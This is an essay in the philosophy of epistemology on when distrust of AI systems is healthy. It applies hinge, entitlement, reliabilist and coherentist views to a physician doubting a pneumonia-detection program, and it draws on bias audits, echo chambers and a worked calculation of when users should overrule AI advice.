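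Some hinges also turn out to be false. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the Moon, and people gave this up about twenty years later without damage to the rest of their thinking. Galileo inherited the certainty that the earth was at the centre of the universe, began to treat it as a hypothesis and then abandoned it. Coliva calls these "de facto" hinges, which only some inquiries need. She distinguishes them from "de jure" hinges, such as the existence of physical objects, which every empirical inquiry needs. She thinks people can question de facto hinges once they have learned how to inquire.

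An example from §613 helps sort the physician's grounds. Wittgenstein says that if water over a gas flame froze, he would be astonished but would assume that some unknown factor was at work, and perhaps leave the matter to physicists. But if he had to doubt the identity of a friend in front of him whom he had known for years, the doubt would spread to everything else. Pritchard concludes that only the certainty about the friend is a hinge. People accept that water boils as common knowledge because they understand that others have good evidence for it.

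Nearly everything the physician could cite against the program is like the boiling water example. If she learned that the follow-up records were wrong about her earlier patients, she would be dismayed and check other records. If she seemed to discover that she had never been a doctor, she would not know which of her other memories she could use to check. Her hinges are beliefs of this second kind, and the colleague who accepts the pneumonia report shares them. Both doctors take it for granted that the patient exists and that the words on the screen stay the same while they read. Hinges therefore explain how the physician can doubt the program at all, but they don't make her doubt any better than her colleague's trust.

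Paaßen and colleagues draw more from Wittgenstein than this. They cite §115 for the idea that people can doubt everything, though not all at once. The section supports only the claim that people cannot doubt everything at once, and it is unclear whether anyone could doubt the existence of physical objects even on its own. They also base a user's distrust of a diagnosis on her experience, but that experience is an ordinary ground, which she can question and sometimes check. If someone challenges her memory of the patients with clots, Wittgenstein does not entitle her to stop giving reasons there.

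### A right to trust without evidence

Crispin Wright's theory of entitlement might give her that right. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, Wright (2004) observes that sceptical arguments rely on the assumption that a warrant to accept something has to be evidence that it is true, and he rejects that assumption. An entitlement, in his sense, is a rational warrant that doesn't consist of evidence. He is mainly interested in what he calls cornerstones. A proposition is a cornerstone of an area of thought if someone without a warrant for it could not claim warrant for anything in that area. For example, it is a cornerstone of history that the world did not begin five minutes ago.

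Wright sets out three kinds of entitlement and tentatively considers a fourth. The one most relevant to the regress concerns inquiry. Someone trying to find something out may take a presupposition of the inquiry on trust if she has no sufficient reason to think it untrue, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure and need justifying in turn, without limit. Sceptics take this regress as a reason to give up, but Wright takes it as a reason to let people begin an inquiry without first justifying the presupposition.

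A technician who tests a hospital's blood analyser with the manufacturer's sample assumes that the sample contains what the label says. She could check the sample with a second instrument, but then she would have to assume that the second instrument worked. If she had to justify every assumption before she started, she would never measure anything. Wright would allow her to rely on the sample unless she had reason to suspect it.

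In *Hinge propositions and the serenity prayer*, Wright (2004) openly admits that an entitlement has no direct connection with how likely the presupposition is to be true. On his view, people may proceed because they have no reason to think their trust misplaced and because otherwise they could not proceed at all. The prayer in the title asks for the serenity to accept what one can't change, the courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to know the difference. In Wright's version, inquirers need the discipline to take responsibility for what they can check, the trust to accept what they must presuppose, and the wisdom to tell these apart. He regards the theory as damage limitation. Coliva thinks he concedes too much. Wright wants a warrant for basic trust because he considers such trust risky, whereas she denies that it carries any risk and so sees no need for a warrant.

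Critics doubt that entitlement is a reason to believe something, rather than only a reason to act on it. Fricker's runner has a reason to step onto the rickety bridge but none to believe that it will hold. Likewise, if an inquiry can't start without some presupposition, that seems to be a reason to act as if the presupposition were true. Allan Hazlett has raised this kind of objection to hinge epistemology in general, and Jakob Ohlhorst published a reply in 2026, so the matter is still in dispute.

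Two further objections concern beliefs that rest on an entitlement. Wright himself worried that knowledge can hardly be secure if its foundations are less so, because their uncertainty would spread to the knowledge built on them. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that this is still a problem. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite worry, that the theory makes it too easy to turn an entitlement into a justified belief. Suppose the physician is merely entitled to assume that the scanner is not producing false images of clots. She sees a clot on the scan, concludes that the patient has one, and infers that this image was not false. She now seems to have a justified belief in something she had only assumed, although she has done nothing to test the scanner.

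A later defence, *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (2022), holds that trust in a cornerstone can be fully warranted even though no possible evidence bears on it. If so, the foundations are not second-rate and pass no defect on to the beliefs that rest on them. This answers the critics only if they grant that a warrant unconnected with truth can be a full one, which they dispute.

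The objection that matters most for AI is that entitlement permits too much. An astrologer's work presupposes that the planets influence people's lives. He may know of nothing he would count as a reason against this, and he could defend it only with more astrology. Two people with incompatible outlooks could each be entitled to their own, and neither would have grounds to criticize the other. Ohlhorst, in *Trust Responsibly*, defends Wright's theory but accepts that it needs a limit, which he draws from the theory of intellectual virtue. On this view, an astrologer who ignores his failed predictions is not entitled to his presupposition, because he does not trust responsibly. This limit rules out the right people, but someone who lacks open-mindedness may not recognize that they lack it.

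Someone could try to claim an entitlement to trust an AI system by describing her project narrowly. If a radiology department sets out to sort ten thousand X-rays overnight with an AI program, its project presupposes that the program works. Wright's second condition blocks the claim, because researchers can compare the program's reports with confirmed diagnoses, which are more secure than unchecked reports. The first condition may also block it, since most hospitals have some evidence of the program's mistakes.

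The physician's own presuppositions are better candidates for entitlement. She can't test her memory as a whole without using it, so she may be entitled to trust it. She isn't entitled to trust her recollection of three particular patients if she could look them up. She can't be entitled to assume that the program is wrong either, because she can read an X-ray without assuming this. So she may be entitled to trust some of what she uses to look for errors, but she still needs a positive reason to suspect an error.

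### Reliability that the user cannot show

A small child who sees a dog in the garden knows that a dog is there, even though she can't explain how eyesight works or show that hers is accurate. Reliabilists, who follow the work of Alvin Goldman in the 1970s, say that her belief is justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The process has to be reliable, but she doesn't have to know that it is. On this view, a chain of grounds can stop at any source that is in fact reliable, and the person who stops there needs no further ground for relying on it.

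Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* traces the term "entitlement" to Tyler Burge, who distinguished it from justification in 1993, eleven years before Wright did. In Burge's sense, a person can be entitled to rely on perception without being able to give or even understand the reasons she is entitled to. Perceptual entitlement depends on how reliable perception is under normal conditions, so Burge's entitlement is tied to truth in a way that Wright's is not.

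Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended reliabilism to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which often take more steps than any scientist could follow. According to their computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that it does:

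- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program computes what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers change the model's assumptions and see whether the result survives.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The method, and others like it, have a record of earlier use.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the design and the results fit what they know about the subject.

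Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that physicians can have good reason to believe the results of an AI system whose workings nobody can follow, because reliability doesn't require transparency. They add that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it, because the physician still has to consider what treatment would be desirable for the patient.

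If they are right, one of the insurance customer's reasons for distrust becomes weaker. As long as someone had tested the system well, being unable to see how it calculates her score would not be a reason to think the score is inaccurate. Her other two reasons would be just as strong as before.

Reliabilism works less well as advice. Suppose two hospitals use similar-looking pneumonia programs. One program detects pneumonia. The other has learned to recognise the portable scanner that staff take to the beds of the sickest patients, so it will fail once healthier patients have portable scans too. Physicians at both hospitals see similar reports and have read similar brochures. According to reliabilists, only the physicians at the first hospital are justified in relying on their program, but no physician could tell from the report whether she is one of them.

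Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge to them. A reader may judge a website by its author's name or by clumsy writing, but a chatbot's false answers have no author to look up and may be as fluent as its true ones.

Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence are meant to help with this problem, but a physician can seldom gather them herself and has to trust the people who do. So the regress returns for anyone who wants to know whether a source is reliable. A reliabilist can reply that someone can be justified without being able to show it, and that only showing it needs more grounds. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who says that nobody is ever justified, but it does not help a physician decide which program to believe. If she trusts a good program merely because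 it is convenient, she will probably trust a bad one for the same reason.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, tries to combine the view that a warrant must be available to the believer with the view that it need not be, and asks how warrant is spread across groups of people. In the hospital, this would mean that somebody should be able to show that the program is reliable, even if the physician on the ward can't. The physician's justification would then depend on whether that person had done the work needed to show it.

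It is also hard to say what has to be reliable. The program may be right about 95% of all chest X-rays but only 70% of those from elderly patients on portable scanners, and the physician's patient belongs to both groups. An update may also change the program's behavior without changing its name. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the process that produces a belief can be described more or less generally, and its success rate varies with the description. A company will prefer to advertise the highest figure, but the physician's best guide is usually the figure for the narrowest group with enough tested cases.

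Reliabilism also allows intuition to be a ground for distrust. The physician's feeling that a report is wrong may be a good ground even if she can't explain it, so long as the program tends to be wrong when she has that feeling. She is more likely to have developed a reliable feeling of this kind if she regularly learns what happened to her patients. The same standard applies to the unease that Paaßen and colleagues include in healthy distrust. A customer's sense that something is not right about her insurer may or may not be a reliable sign of bad practices, and she can't tell which from how strong it is.

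### Grounds that support one another

Coherentists think a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, which are justified in the same way, rather than by a chain of reasons. Susan Haack, who is not a pure coherentist, compares the structure of evidence to a crossword. A solver is confident of one answer partly because it fits the answers that cross it, and confident of those partly because they fit the first. This is circular, but nobody thinks the solver is just guessing. The clues, which correspond to experience, also support the answers.

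The physician's grounds often work like this. She might suspect a clot because the patient's breathlessness came on suddenly, one calf is swollen, and a radiologist is unhappy with the program's reading. None of these would be enough alone, but together they make a reasonable case, and she could question any one of them while relying on the rest.

C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement among sources can be stronger evidence than any of them provides alone. Suppose several witnesses, none of them very reliable, separately report that a blue van hit a gate. A careless or dishonest witness could have described almost any vehicle, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all made the same mistake. The best explanation for their agreement is that they saw a blue van.

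The argument fails if they spoke to one another first, because a single mistake could then account for every report. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. He learns only what the paper printed. The insurance customer would be doing something similar if she cited a newspaper article and a friend in the industry whose opinion came from that article.

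The value of agreement between sources depends on whether they share errors. Two accurate thermometers in the same room will nearly always agree because both respond to the temperature, and this doesn't make one of them redundant. But if both were set using the same faulty instrument, their agreement shows very little, since they would agree even if they were wrong. Partly independent sources can still help, as long as they don't share all their mistakes.

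Medical signs need the same care. Pneumonia can cause a fast pulse, a low oxygen level and a raised D-dimer (a blood test doctors use when they suspect a clot), so the physician might well find all three in a patient with no clot. The swollen calf is a better reason to doubt the pneumonia report, because a clot in the lung often starts in the leg and pneumonia does not usually make one calf swell.

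An AI system can share errors with the people who check it. If its developers trained it on the hospital's old records, in which doctors often recorded clots as pneumonia, it may have learned to make the same mistake. Its agreement with an experienced doctor would then add little support to her opinion. If a radiologist reads the program's report before looking at the X-ray, his agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The physician can usually find out about such connections, but only by trusting somebody's account of how the program was trained or whether the radiologist read the report first.

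Coherence also has a well-known weakness, which is that false stories can be coherent. A man who thinks that the hospital is hiding the program's failures can dismiss good test results as fabricated and attribute the absence of complaints to suppression. His beliefs probably fit together better than those of a physician with a few puzzling cases on her mind. Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour replied that a justified system of beliefs must include observations that people do not choose and that can upset the rest of the system. The man's beliefs fail this test, because he would interpret any observation in their favour.

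On this reply, agreement alone is not enough. Witnesses who merely guess give no support to what they say, even when their guesses coincide, so each ground must have some credibility of its own before agreement can increase it. Erik Olsson made a formal case for this in *Against Coherence* (2005), and BonJour himself later gave up coherentism. Coherence therefore more plausibly strengthens grounds that already have some credibility than creates justification from nothing. That initial credibility may come from reliability or from an entitlement, and hinges make it possible to assess the grounds at all.

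### Could the AI system become something people leave unquestioned?

The four answers have different consequences for the physician and for the program she distrusts.

| Answer | What she may leave unquestioned | Could the program be among these things? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinges | Certainties she would need in order to check anything | Only if people could no longer make sense of checking it |
| Entitlement | Presuppositions that she has no reason to doubt and could not justify from anything more secure | Not while she can test it against something more secure |
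| Reliability | Any source that is in fact reliable in cases like hers | Yes, if it is reliable |
| Coherence | Any one ground at a time, while she questions another | Yes, for a time, but its support counts only so far as its errors are separate |

*Hinges and AI* (Coliva, 2026) applies the idea of hinge trust to AI. Coliva argues that hinge trust explains people's trust in AI, when they have it, better than accounts that build moral expectations into trust. She also argues that most current debates about trust in AI are really about whether AI is trustworthy. A person may have hinge trust in a chatbot, as in a rope or a search engine, even though nothing the chatbot tells her is a hinge. The person's trust also doesn't make the chatbot trustworthy, so Coliva distinguishes trust from trustworthiness.

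At present, an AI system is more like the boiling water than the old friend. When a chatbot gives a wrong date, people are annoyed and look it up elsewhere. Even if the pneumonia program failed badly, the hospital would know how to proceed, because radiologists could read the X-rays and laboratories could test for bacteria.

This could change. In §§96–97 Wittgenstein compares a person's picture of the world to a river. Some propositions harden and form the bed along which others flow, and over time hard ones may become fluid and fluid ones hard. A proposition can harden without anyone deciding that it should. Coliva notes that some certainties set the standard for using a word. If someone doubted in ordinary circumstances that the thing in front of her was a hand, it would no longer be clear what she meant by "hand". If medical students learned from the program's labels what pneumonia looks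 like on an X-ray, and their teachers had learned it the same way, they might come to treat the program's reading as the standard for using the word "pneumonia". A student could then hardly suspect the program of a mistake, because she would have no other idea of a correct reading.

Pneumonia would probably never become such a case completely. It makes people ill as well as showing up on X-rays, and a patient who doesn't recover on antibiotics gives doctors a reason to look again. The danger is greater when no later outcome can test a system's output. For example, if a system scores an applicant's suitability for a job and she doesn't get it, her performance in the job can't be used to check the score.

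Reliabilists could accept such dependence as long as the system remained accurate, even if nobody could any longer tell if it stopped being accurate. On Wright's view, people would come closer to being entitled to trust the system as they lost the more secure ways of testing it. This result is uncomfortable because they would have gained the right by forgetting how to check. Coherentists would have the clearest objection, because the other grounds would no longer be separate from the system. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to distrust the program therefore has a reason to keep some ways of diagnosing pneumonia that don't depend on it.

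## What makes one distrust healthier than another?

All healthy distrust depends on trust in something, so this dependence alone doesn't make one form of distrust healthier than another. Paaßen and colleagues therefore compare forms of distrust by what a person has to trust in order to hold them. For example, if a physician doubts a diagnosis because of her experience, how healthy her distrust is depends on how good that experience is.

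They also require the reason for distrust to have some relation to what the technology does or is meant to do. A patient might distrust a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays because its logo reminds her of a bank that once cheated her. Her memory may be accurate, but it has no bearing on what the program does.

A person therefore can't develop a healthy distrust of a system at will. She first needs some insight of her own into what the system is doing. Paaßen and colleagues say she might get this from experience with the task or the technology, from training, or from media reports about racist AI. She may also recognise that a system continues a form of discrimination she already knows, even if she doesn't know how the system works.

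### No view of a system is best for every purpose

Paaßen and colleagues accept such different grounds partly because of an idea from Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad argued that any apparatus for observing the world makes some observations possible and rules out others. In a classic example from quantum physics, physicists who send light through two slits can set up their equipment to produce an interference pattern or to record which slit each photon went through, but no setup does both fully.

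People who examine the pneumonia program face a milder version of this. A radiologist can see that it missed a shadow on one X-ray, but not why. An engineer who studies the training data may find out why, though she couldn't diagnose a patient. A statistician with ten thousand results may discover that the program fails more often with one group of patients, which the other two would probably never notice.

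Paaßen and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the context, no view of a technology is best. But once somebody says what she wants to know, some views are clearly better than others. A doctor who wants to know whether her patient has pneumonia should ask the radiologist, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the program should probably start with the statistician.

Power also affects who has grounds for distrust. In 1998 the political theorist Linda Zerilli used Wittgenstein's philosophy to argue that feminist politics is more a struggle over what counts as ordinary than a dispute about what is true of women. Paaßen and colleagues apply this to technology. White people can often use a racially biased system without noticing that they are trusting its developers to have trained it properly, because nothing goes wrong for them. People the system fails experience failure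 as ordinary. An engineer who treats breakdowns as exceptions to normal use is taking one group's experience as normal.

### The case of facial analysis

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she found that face-detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. This gave her a reason to distrust the software, while lighter-skinned users had no reason to suspect a problem. But she couldn't tell from her experience how common such failures were or which products had them.

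In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Overall accuracy was still between about 88% and 94%, and the companies could have truthfully advertised those figures.

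Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies again after they had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies the earlier audit had left out, and found rates of 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon. That year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 programs for a different task, recognising whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched two Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as two white faces, but some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces.

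Companies have since changed or withdrawn all the products these figures describe. The figures support the claim that people whom a system fails can have better grounds for distrust than others, but those grounds can quickly go out of date. By 2019, a darker-skinned woman who distrusted Microsoft's program because of the 2018 results would have been relying on old information. If she distrusted Amazon's program because of those results, she would have been right, although *Gender Shades* had not covered it.

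Medicine has similar cases. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) cites Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A check of how well the program predicted costs could have missed this problem, which is a good reason for Paaßen and colleagues to mention what a technology is meant to do as well as what it does.

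De Proost and Pozzi object to the question of why Black patients don't trust medical AI, because asking it assumes that the trust of privileged white patients is normal and everyone else's distrust is a defect to correct. They want people to examine the institution instead. Their objection is a fair reason to begin an investigation there, but it doesn't make every doubt a good one. A patient from a group that medicine has treated badly has a reason to suspect a new program and may still be wrong about it.

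### Distrust built on bad sources

The comparison seems to work well for physicians and auditors, but it is harder to apply to people whose distrust rests entirely on bad support, even when there is plenty of it.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways groups cut themselves off. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some relevant sources, perhaps because they get their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders and must share that distrust to belong. Contrary evidence can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect or even strengthen the distrust, because leaders have often told members in advance what critics will say. When critics then say it, the leaders seem to have been right. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

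One of Nguyen's examples is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant housed a child-trafficking ring. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread decided he must be a paid actor and took his report as further evidence of the conspiracy.

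The beliefs of someone in an echo chamber can look much like those of someone who is right. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. An observer who considered only his suspicion and how readily he dismissed what others told him might group him with the members of the Pizzagate forum. Nguyen faults echo chambers because their members discredit people merely for being outsiders, whether or not they are reliable.

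Distrust of a whole group can be healthy. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* discusses Meena Krishnamurthy's 2015 defence of distrust as a protection against tyranny. Her main example is Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates. King thought they had the right reasons to act but that fear and inertia kept them passive, and he was confident that they would not, on their own, do what justice required. Unlike the distrust in an echo chamber, King's rested on a specific expectation about what the moderates would fail to do, so they could have proved him wrong by doing it.

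Krishnamurthy defines politically valuable distrust as a confident belief that someone will not act justly. D'Cruz replies that people often distrust a doctor or a politician without expecting any particular failure. A patient may suspect only that her doctor is inattentive or too willing to accept gifts from drug companies. D'Cruz seems right about how people distrust, but a vague suspicion is harder to disprove than a specific prediction, which makes it less healthy in one respect.

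Distrust tends to spread, too. D'Cruz gives the example of someone who refuses a man's offer to wire her house because she thinks he doesn't know the limits of his competence. She also has a reason to doubt him about the plumbing. If she thinks he made the offer because he doesn't care what happens to her, she will doubt him about almost everything. A doctor who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may similarly start to doubt its arithmetic. That could be reasonable if the chatbot shows no sign of uncertainty about either, but the invented reference is poor evidence about a separate program that reads X-rays.

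Distrust can also produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. People who distrust someone interpret ambiguous behaviour as further proof, and they may treat him so coldly that he behaves worse. Distrust won't make a program behave worse, but it limits what people learn about the program, just as it limits what they learn about one another. Someone who relies on a bad program will probably find out, whereas someone who avoids a good one never sees the mistakes it would have prevented. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) uses this difference in feedback to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. In its experiment, people became less cynical when they learned how every stranger would have behaved, including the ones they had chosen not to trust.

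### Does the comparison only move the regress?

One could object that Paaßen and colleagues have only pushed the problem back a step. To find out whether a person's distrust is healthy, we have to ask whether her sources deserve trust, and this seems to depend on the sources behind them, and so on. Relevance is the only criterion Paaßen and colleagues offer for ranking sources, and the source that the Pizzagate forum's members trusted met it, since it was about the restaurant.

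The objection is correct that a comparison does not give anyone a complete justification, but it doesn't need to. A cook can find out which of two thermometers is worse by putting both in boiling water, without a theory of heat. Similarly, two doctors who disagree about the pneumonia program share many certainties and methods, and can usually agree on a later scan or blood culture that would show who was right. The comparison fails only when people share too little to agree on any such check. Leaders of echo chambers try to create this situation by discrediting everyone who could carry out a check.

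Paaßen and colleagues supply one usable test, relevance. Tests of independence, sensitivity and openness to correction can be built from other writers' work, although none of those writers presents them as tests for distrust of AI.

A fact about the company that makes a program can be a relevant ground for distrusting the program, as long as someone can explain how that fact affects what the program does or how people use it. D'Cruz quotes Trudy Govier's list of conditions that warrant distrust, which includes lying, breaking promises, manipulation, corruption, incompetence and lack of concern for others. Only incompetence could literally apply to the pneumonia program, but the other conditions could apply to the company that makes it. If the company lied about an earlier product, for example, that bears on whether to believe its accuracy figures for this one.

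Reasons for distrust should also be independent of the distrusted party. This test extends Nguyen's discussion of when agreement counts as evidence. He describes a man who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Even if each adviser reached that view alone, their agreement is weak evidence, because the way he chose them guaranteed it. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it evaluates a program only on cases the manufacturer picked.

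But independence matters less for distrust than for trust. If the manufacturer warns that its program misses pneumonia in small children, a doctor has an excellent reason to distrust it for those patients, since the company had little to gain by admitting this. Nguyen also accepts that people can add weight to a claim even when they rely on one another. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data, but they have good reasons for trusting the specialists who did.

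Sensitivity concerns whether a person would distrust the system even if it were good. Robert Nozick introduced the term in 1981 for beliefs that someone would not hold if they were false. Two cases in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (Starke and Ienca, 2024) illustrate it, though the paper doesn't use the term. In one, a patient from an ethnic minority distrusts a diagnostic system because she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations. In the other, a man distrusts a good system because he thinks the company's Jewish chief executive is part of a world conspiracy. The patient would not have had her reason for distrust if the developers had included data from her group, whereas no improvement to the system would affect the man's reason.

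Starke and Ienca add that someone can be wrong to distrust even a bad system, if the reason is baseless. A person who rejects a bad system because of an imaginary conspiracy avoids a bad diagnosis, but will also reject a good system. Trusting a good program merely because it is convenient has the same problem, since the reason is unrelated to the program's quality.

This test has two limits. If a company repaired its program overnight, a doctor who had seen it fail would still reasonably distrust it in the morning. The test should therefore be whether she would have come to distrust the program if it had been good all along. Even this version can be too demanding. If nine out of ten programs of a certain kind fail outside the hospital that developed them, an engineer can reasonably doubt the next one before anyone has tried it, even though she would also have doubted it if it were the exception.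 The failure rate justifies asking for a trial, but it is much weaker evidence that this program is bad than a failed trial would be.

A person whose distrust is open to correction would give it up if good evidence showed that the system worked. Members of the Pizzagate forum failed this test when they treated Welch's report as support for their theory. *Vices of Distrust* (Carter and Meehan, 2024) attributes some failures to trust to epistemic vices, meaning faults in how a person forms beliefs. That description fits someone who could easily look at the evidence and won't, but it would be unfair to someone who rejects reassurance from an institution that has lied to her before. A person can be open to correction without believing whatever the powerful say. King didn't have to accept moderates' assurances that they supported civil rights, but he would have had a reason to reconsider if they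 had acted without pressure. So it helps to ask both what would change a person's mind and whom she would believe about it.

### Four people who distrust one program

Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia program on all its patients, and four people distrust it for different reasons. A radiologist has found pneumonia cases that it missed. A software engineer suspects that it responds to a stamp the hospital puts on some X-rays rather than to the lungs. A patient went home after the program missed her pneumonia, and later read a study in which researchers found that it misses more cases in her ethnic group. The fourth person follows an online channel whose presenters say that hospitals use the program to save money by sending sick people home.

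| | Relevance | Independence | Sensitivity | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Yes | Yes, if he reads each X-ray before he sees the program's report | Only if he counts its successes as well as its mistakes | Yes, if he would accept a comparison with later scans |
| Engineer | Yes | Mostly, though she may need the company's help to examine the software | Yes, if she covers the stamp and the result changes | Yes, if she would accept a trial on unstamped X-rays |
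| Patient | Yes | Yes, if the researchers had no tie to the company | Strong for the study, weak for her own case | Yes, if she would accept new figures for her group |
| Follower of the channel | Yes | From the hospital, yes, but his sources copy one another | No | No |

The radiologist has the most direct access to the program's mistakes, but his expertise doesn't guarantee that his distrust is healthy. Any program that reads thousands of X-rays will miss some cases, and a missed pneumonia is easier to remember than a hundred correct reports. If he remembers only the failures, he would distrust even a very good program. He may also have an interest in finding fault, since the program could take over part of his work. He can deal with both problems by recording every disagreement and having someone else compare the records with later scans.

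The engineer can discover without any medical knowledge that covering a stamp on an X-ray changes the program's diagnosis. This serious fault would give her a reason to distrust every report on a stamped X-ray. It would not show that any particular report was wrong, because a patient with a stamped X-ray may well have pneumonia. If she only knows that other programs have learned such shortcuts, she has weaker grounds for distrust, but they justify a trial.

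The patient's situation is realistic. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that programs they had trained on large public collections of chest X-rays more often overlooked disease in Black patients, women and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The patient's own missed diagnosis is weak evidence by itself, since the program makes mistakes with every group. Combined with the study, it gives her a good reason to ask for a second reading. The radiologist might never have found that reason himself if most of the X-rays he reads come from other groups. But the study does not give her a reason to warn a neighbour from a group for which the program works well.

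The follower of the channel has relevant grounds for his distrust, since the channel is about this program and what it does to patients, and its presenters are clearly independent of the hospital. Relevance and independence from the distrusted party are therefore not enough to rule out distrust with bad sources. The presenters would have made the same accusation about an accurate program, and he takes every favourable trial as a sign of how far the cover-up extends. If the program really does miss too many cases, he is right to avoid it, but only by luck.

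He could still have a good reason for distrust, whatever else he believes. If the presenters one day describe the study of the patient's ethnic group accurately, he will have a reason he can check by reading the study. The tests apply to each reason separately, and someone can have both a good and a bad reason for the same distrust.

The follower might also apply the tests to himself and conclude that he passes them all. Nguyen is pessimistic that people can detect an echo chamber from the inside, because they judge outside sources using beliefs they got from the chamber. Before the hospital runs a new trial, it may help to ask all four people what result would change their minds and who would have to run the trial. The follower can still explain the result away, but he will have to explain his earlier answer too.

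## Can someone who knows less than the system have good grounds to distrust it?

People often turn to AI for help with things they don't understand well. A patient who describes her symptoms to a diagnostic chatbot can seldom judge its answer as an expert would. If the chatbot is also right more often than she is, she may seem to have no good grounds for distrusting anything it tells her.

### Would she need perfect knowledge?

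As Peters points out, only a user who understood the task perfectly could follow AI whenever it is right and never when it is wrong. Such a user would hardly need AI's help, and would at most use it as a mathematician uses a calculator.

This argument rules out perfect reliance, but it doesn't settle whether a user with partial knowledge can do better than someone who always follows the system. To do better, she would need to know something about where the system goes wrong or where she does well. How much this knowledge helps depends on how often she and the system are each right.

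### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a user and an AI system answer the same yes/no questions, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The user is right 70% of the time and the system 90%. Their mistakes are independent, so the user is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than when it is right.

The system is right and she is wrong on 27% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). They therefore disagree on 34% of the questions, and when they do, the system is right about 79% of the time (0.27/0.34).

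The table shows how this changes with other accuracies. The system's accuracies of 90% and 45% are the highest and lowest that Peters gave the simulated AI advice in his experiments.

| User's accuracy | System's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 34% | 79% |
| 70% | 45% | 52% | 26% |
| 95%, as she wrongly believes | 90% | 14%, by her estimate | 32%, by her estimate |

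When two independent sources disagree about a yes/no question, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. So a user who knows only that she is right 70% of the time and the system 90% should not overrule it, because she would be right more often if she always accepted the system's answer.

But she can still have a good reason to be wary. Before she compares answers, the chance that the system is wrong is 10%. If she disagrees with it, the chance rises to about 21%, and if she agrees, it falls to about 5%. If she could have someone check every answer she disagrees with, she would send off 34 out of 100, including 7 of the system's 10 mistakes. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. Peters thinks the healthy amount of distrust may be almost none for a creative task and a great deal for medical advice.

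She may also be much more accurate on some questions than on others. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on four questions in ten, and about 53% of the time, little better than guessing, on the other six. Her average is still 70%. If she can tell the two kinds of question apart, and the system is right 90% of the time on both, she should trust herself on the questions she knows well and follow the system on the rest. She would then be right 92% of the time, better than either alone. A user can therefore know less than a system overall and still have good grounds to reject some of its answers.

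All this depends on her mistakes being independent of the system's. If she does no better than chance on the questions the system gets wrong, perhaps because those are hard for everyone, her disagreements will catch five of its ten mistakes instead of seven. If she makes all the same mistakes, they will catch none.

### Where the two estimates come from

To do the calculation, the user needs estimates of the system's accuracy and her own, and she has to trust the source of each estimate.

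*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people don't know how accurate an AI adviser is. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and earned money for picking the genuine one. After making their own guesses, they saw the guesses of GPT-4, a language model, and could switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4's guesses were correct roughly 20% of the time for some participants, 40% for others and 60% for the rest. Random guesses would be correct a third of the time.

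Participants who had the worst adviser and weren't told its accuracy scored lower than they had alone. Those who were told relied on it less, and their scores didn't drop. Disclosure made no difference with the best adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to participants' expectations, which were too high for the weaker advisers and about right for the best one.

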